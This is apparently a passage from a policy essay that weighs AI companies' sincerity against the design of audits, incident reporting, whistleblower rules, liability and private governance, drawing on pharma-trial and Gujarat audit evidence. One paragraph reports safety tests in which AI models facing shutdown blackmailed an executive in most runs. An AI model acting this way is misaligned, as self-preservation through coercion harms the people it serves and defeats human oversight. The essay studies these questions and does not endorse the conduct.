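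The 249 cases are not necessarily all capture. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest, but Birhane and colleagues' taxonomy includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair rules, even if no policy changed. Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and who labelled them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts collected but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Two researchers first labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, so the published counts reflect a good deal of negotiation.

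The study's list of industry arguments is more useful for judging AI companies' warnings. Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring arguments that the articles reported in support of industry positions. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires speed. Warnings of catastrophe are not among the 11. If such warnings were the industry's main way of resisting regulation, as Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch suggests, we would expect them to be on the list. Their absence isn't conclusive, because researchers cataloguing the industry's excuses for avoiding regulation might not have counted a warning as one. But it suggests that companies mostly resist AI rules with the arguments other industries use.

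### Findings that embarrass the companies

AI companies also publish research that makes their own products look bad. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers. In one fictional scenario, a model working for a company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The scenario was artificial and left the models few alternatives, but a company concerned only with its image could have tested only its competitors' models.

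Publishing alarming results counts against the view that AI companies publish only what flatters them. It is weaker evidence that they are candid in general, because an alarming result can also support a company's case for the rules it favours. Tobacco companies got no such help from finding that cigarettes cause cancer. Publishing a commercially embarrassing finding, such as that a safeguard customers rely on doesn't work, is better evidence of honesty.

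We also can't judge a company's candour from its publications alone. If it ran 20 tests with bad results and published the five most interesting, it would look unusually frank despite withholding the other 15. Birhane and colleagues cite other research that lists selective publication of internal results among the ways AI companies may distort the evidence.

### How doctors read industry-funded trials

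Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and researchers have spent decades measuring how the funding affects the results. The most thorough summary is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

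More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). Bias is one possible explanation. Another is that companies pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to expect success. Other scientists may also be more likely to cite trials that succeed.

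The effect of funding may also differ between kinds of research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about this effect outside clinical trials. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits when industry had not paid. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance. It still illustrates why readers might trust a company's measurements more than its interpretation of them.

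Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors respond to industry funding in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether each trial's methods were strong, medium or weak, and whether the summary mentioned no funder, a drug company, or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

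They reported the results as odds ratios. If half of the doctors would prescribe a drug, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 would reduce the odds to 1 to 2, so a third would prescribe it. The table applies the study's odds ratios for willingness to prescribe, assuming that half of the doctors would otherwise prescribe the drug.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Share who would prescribe, starting from 50% |
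|---|---|---|
| Strong methods instead of medium | 3.07 | 75% |
| Weak methods instead of medium | 0.64 | 39% |
| Industry funding instead of no funder named | 0.68 | 40% |
| Industry funding instead of NIH funding | 0.52 | 34% |

The doctors considered the quality of the methods, but they also marked trials down for industry funding, whether the methods were strong or weak. They even rated identically described methods as less rigorous when a company had funded the trial.

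### Whether the discount is a mistake

It is reasonable to trust an industry study somewhat less than an independent one, even when it looks sound. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A drug with a favourable result then has an 80% chance of working. If an industry trial gives a favourable result for 90% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that don't, the chance is only about 69%.

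Lundh and colleagues found that standard measures of a trial's quality did not explain why industry results were more favourable. Good methods may therefore not remove the need for this discount, because they may not make false positives as rare in industry trials as in independent ones. A company can run a careful trial and still choose a weak treatment to compare its drug with, or decline to publish the result. Doctors can reasonably distrust a well-designed industry trial for these reasons, but they are wrong to rate its methods lower because of who paid for it.

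We can't apply these numbers directly to AI companies' warnings. Doctors in the experiment judged evidence that a company would use to sell a drug. An AI company's claim that its model is safe is similar, and seems to deserve a similar discount. A warning that the model is dangerous is different, because it only partly serves the company's interests. For many claims, readers of AI research also have no equivalent of the NIH trial, because no outsider has tested the same model.

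### What the public thinks

Americans distrusted AI companies before the break-ins of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results the following year in *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Pew asked about 1,000 AI experts the same questions, and the figures were 55% and 56%.

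People who distrust the companies don't necessarily want the government to take over. In the same survey, 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

The wording of such questions matters a great deal. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. This suggests that stronger rules would be popular, but we can't infer from it how many people would support a licence requirement that delayed a product they wanted. Pew's question about companies concerns their conduct, not their honesty, so someone could think that OpenAI develops AI irresponsibly and still fully believe it when it says that AI is dangerous.

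None of these polls or studies tests whether lobbying changes how much people believe AI companies' warnings. Tran and colleagues counted evidence without measuring anyone's beliefs, Wei and colleagues asked experts about influence on policy, and Kesselheim and colleagues varied who paid for the research but not what the company asked legislators to do.

An experiment like the one on doctors could fill this gap. Researchers could give all readers the same warning from an AI company and randomly tell some that the company had lobbied for a strict safety law, some that it had lobbied against one, and others nothing about its lobbying. They would need to ask separately whether readers think the danger is real, whether the company believes in it, and whether the rules it favours would help. If learning that the company had opposed a strict law made readers much less worried about the danger itself,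 the companies' lobbying would do harm even where it failed to change the law.

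## Rules that do not depend on trusting the company

Legislators can regulate an AI company without first deciding whether it means what it says about catastrophe. They can ask whether a rule would still work if the company were insincere, and how much it would burden a sincere one. A voluntary pledge does nothing to restrain an insincere company. Requiring a licence for every model might, but it would also delay harmless products. Outside audits may be a good compromise, though whether they work depends a great deal on who picks the auditor.

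### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for its dirtier factories. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

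Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

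Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. The exact size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When Duflo and her colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

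Honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. This is probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest measures against small violations. It took such measures, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was slightly over.

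The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose, and a lenient auditor keeps getting work if factories still choose. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, with factories paying a fixed price.

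### Who should choose AI auditors

From 2028 the largest AI developers will choose and pay the auditors that Illinois requires. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, from a company reviewing itself up to an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. Most outside audits of algorithms are one grade below the top, because the audited company pays the separate organisation that does the work. The White House accord is looser still, since it calls for an external auditor but sets no detailed standards and assigns no agency to supervise (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*).

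The Illinois rules on auditors' independence, like Gujarat's old safeguards, leave the auditor hoping to be hired again. Suppose a critical report carries a 50% chance of losing a client whose future fees are worth $5 million. An honest auditor then loses $2.5 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million in other business, the average loss from lying is only $1 million. A regulator could remove most of the loss from honesty by assigning auditors itself. If developers still chose their auditors, the regulator could make honesty more profitable than lying by repeating enough of the auditors' tests to catch more than one false report in eight.

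Illinois also does not license AI auditors. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the law, points out that the law creates no register of auditors and no board to discipline bad ones. Large accounting firms know how to audit but would have to build expertise in frontier AI. The specialist laboratories have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers. California will make AI auditors register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on the register.

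A state could copy Gujarat by charging every large developer a fixed fee, assigning auditors at random from an approved list, and paying a second team to repeat some of the auditors' tests on a saved copy of the same model. A sincere company would lose little beyond the fee and the right to choose who sees its secrets. Keith reports that Utah legislators, who are considering compulsory audits, are already discussing the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their auditors.

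The comparison has limits. Two honest teams measuring a factory's discharge should roughly agree, but the danger a tester finds in an AI model depends partly on how hard the tester looks. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms to choose from, while only a few groups can test frontier models, so the same auditor would keep being assigned to the same developer. Duflo and her colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor surely would. Assigning auditors also wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors may own shares in AI companies or later take jobs with them.

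An independent auditor could still miss deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. The paper recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body to audit the auditors. It also recommends exploring other ways of paying for audits, which the Gujarat results suggest should be a priority.

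Some future auditors may themselves be AI systems, which creates another problem. *Who Audits Whom* warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. If a developer misses a fault with probability p and the auditor misses it with probability q, the chance that both miss it is:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1% of faults. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. Using the same software can make auditors' mistakes correlated, so regulators should ask what software an auditor uses as well as who pays it.

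An insincere company could pass even a perfectly conducted Illinois audit by writing a weak plan and following it. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would instead judge whether the company's precautions were rigorous enough, according to CBS News.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents, but this works only if the company notices an incident and admits to it. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in business if an incident became known, and a cover-up has a 10% chance of discovery. With a fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, hiding the incident costs about $5 million on average, while reporting it costs $50 million. The fine would have to exceed $450 million for reporting to be cheaper.

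Better detection would help more than a somewhat larger fine. Victims could report break-ins directly, and inspectors could check a random sample of the company's records. The penalty should be for concealment, not for the incident itself, because a company punished for every accident it finds has a reason to stop looking. OpenAI made a similar point in 2022 about the EU's draft AI Act. For a sincere company, reporting takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment.

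Employees can reveal what a company hides, if they can do it without losing their jobs. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees of AI companies who disclose problems.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how such protection can fall short. In October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the company dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who read about the case may hesitate before speaking to an evaluator, and SB 53 does not list private evaluators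 among those to whom staff may safely report. A law that requires audits could add the auditors to that list. This would do little harm to a sincere company, as long as the auditors had to keep its trade secrets.

### Government tests, capability triggers and liability

A government testing office does not depend on developers for income. OpenAI has asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. Companies would have to wait for the results even if they were sincere. An insincere company could still undermine the tests by delaying access or supplying a weaker version, so the office needs the power to demand the model and choose what to test. It also needs funding, which Congress can withhold.

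Laws also have to specify which models need testing. Most go by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability after the main stage of training. Requirements based on measured capability track danger more closely. Anthropic's draft federal bill took this approach to blocking dangerous models.

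Under a capability trigger, extra duties apply only once a model is found to have a dangerous capability, so developers benefit from not finding it. One solution is to presume that any model above a certain size is dangerous until an outside tester shows otherwise. A careless test would then leave the extra duties in place. The drawback is that sincere companies with large but harmless models would have to wait for the tester.

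AI developers already face liability under ordinary negligence law. This liability doesn't rely on them to report anything, but it deters the largest disasters least, because no company could pay for them. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, and that claimants tend to sue the richest company involved. He compares suing an AI developer over a customer's crime to suing a telephone company over a fraudulent call. The comparison is imperfect, because developers train their models to refuse to help with fraud, which a telephone company can't do with its network.

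Liability rules can also make audits less reliable. Under California's SB 813, an audit can reduce a developer's legal exposure. This makes a favourable report more valuable to the developer, which increases the pressure to write one on an auditor who hopes for repeat business.

### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator became too friendly with the company, the group could expose their deal or sue, so the company would have to win over both the regulator and the group.

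Parts of this idea exist outside AI. For example, American citizens can sue polluters under the Clean Water Act. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's code of practice. Its drafters consulted campaign groups, but being consulted gives those groups much less power than a right to enforce the code would.

A public-interest group can be captured too. For example, Public First Action would be a poor choice to watch over Anthropic, which is one of its donors. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the seat, so that a compliant group can lose it. Sharing the regulator's files with a group is riskier for AI than for most polluters, because the files might include ways to get a model to help build a weapon. The group would need secure premises and vetted staff, which many campaign groups can't afford. A sincere company would risk leaks and some unjustified lawsuits.

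### Making lobbying visible

Congress could require federal lobbying reports to state the company's position on each bill, which they currently omit. Colorado and Iowa already require lobbyists to declare their position on a bill, so the requirement is evidently workable. Such a rule would have helped when OpenAI backed the Illinois liability shield and later called its blanket support an oversight, because somebody at the company would have had to decide which parts of the bill it supported. The rule would not cover vague private advice that mentions no bill, and there is little evidence on whether declaring positions changes what companies ask for.

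Investors have gone further with oil companies, asking them to report whether their lobbying, and that of their trade associations, matches their climate policies. After such a review in 2019, Shell left an American refiners' association. In 2021 a majority of votes at Exxon's annual meeting supported a request for a similar report, yet InfluenceMap still finds that Exxon's lobbying opposes the goals of the Paris Agreement. These reports seem able to change which associations a company funds, but there is much less evidence that they change its own lobbying.

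A report on an AI company's lobbying could list the company's position on each bill, the positions of its trade associations, and political donations that its officials helped plan. It should compare them with the company's safety policy. Google, for example, would have to explain its membership of NetChoice. An insincere company could pass this comparison by weakening its policy to match its lobbying, so an outsider should write the report and note any such change. Shareholders may care less than campaigners hope, although an investor with a small stake in every company would lose a great deal if one of them caused a catastrophe.

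### The case against new regulation

Some scholars think that most of these rules would do more harm than good. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators have reacted to new technologies since the printing press with wonder, then fear, then bad laws. They can't predict where a technology is going, so they write detailed rules for its current version. Changing a rule is so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it. The largest companies also help to shape the rules, which end up protecting them from competitors. Dickinson would rely instead on general laws about injury, contract and fraud, which judges can apply to new cases.

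Ball accepts that frontier AI needs special oversight but doubts that a central government regulator could provide it. Agencies adopt technology slowly and struggle to hire specialists. Congress may also underfund them, as Ball says it has done with the office that enforces chip export controls, even though both parties support the controls. A threshold written for today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that can't afford to comply.

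Ball also worries that people outside the AI industry could capture the regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose work to AI. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review everything an AI writes in their field. People debating whether AI companies will capture their regulator tend to overlook this danger.

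These are good reasons to avoid detailed instructions about how to build a model, but weaker reasons to avoid rules that require less knowledge. An agency does not need to understand frontier AI to assign auditors by lottery or to protect an employee who reports a danger, though it does need experts to repeat the auditors' tests. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited capable staff. Revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois also exempt most small firms. Dickinson's general laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt, which is tolerable for a faulty elevator but not for a catastrophe.

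### Private governance

Ball proposes instead that private bodies regulate AI developers under government licence. A developer could choose one of several licensed bodies, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be immune from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, including if the model escaped during testing. The idea builds on a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Ball wrote his version while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a similar scheme.

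Competition between the private regulators should keep costs down and encourage better testing methods. A sincere developer could pick a competent regulator and get more legal certainty than it has now, so this design probably burdens sincere companies less than any other strict one. It may also appeal to legislators such as those in Utah, who want audits without a larger government.

An insincere developer would look for the most lenient auditor. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares independent AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank could go to another agency if the first would not give the top rating. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

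Ball proposes a safeguard against this. If a private body is negligent, the government can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its immunity. This would give companies a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year and losing immunity would cost it $400 million, the developer still gains on average by choosing the lenient body as long as the yearly chance of revocation is below 5%.

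Officials might also be reluctant to use a penalty that hits several leading companies at once. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. And revocation that follows a disaster comes too late to prevent it.

Private governance places little burden on sincere companies but is unreliable against insincere ones. One fix, based on the Gujarat example, is for the government to assign each developer to a licensed body and repeat some of that body's tests. The bodies could then compete on accuracy. But developers would lose the freedom to choose their own body, which is part of the scheme's appeal to industry, and an insincere company could still decline to join unless the law required it to.

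| Design | Would it restrain an insincere company? | Cost to a sincere company | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by a firm the developer picks | Only partly | A fee and staff time | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Audit by an assigned and re-checked firm | Yes, if penalties follow | A fee, and secrets shared with a stranger | Few qualified auditors; results are hard to repeat |
| Incident reports | Only if concealment is likely to come to light | Embarrassment and staff time | The company has to notice and admit the incident |
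| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if staff dare to speak | Some risk of leaks | It may not cover talking to evaluators |
| Government testing | Yes, with guaranteed access | Some delay | Funding and staff |
| Duties triggered by capability | Yes, if outsiders run the tests | Delay for harmless models | It can reward weak testing |
| Liability | Yes for moderate harm, poorly for catastrophe | Legal uncertainty | A company can't pay more than it has |
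| Role for public-interest groups | Yes, if they can sue | Leaks and some weak lawsuits | The group may depend on industry money |
| Lobbying disclosure | It exposes mismatches but does not forbid them | Very little | Little evidence that it changes lobbying |
| Private governance | Not if the developer picks its regulator | Low, with immunity in return | Competition may reward leniency |
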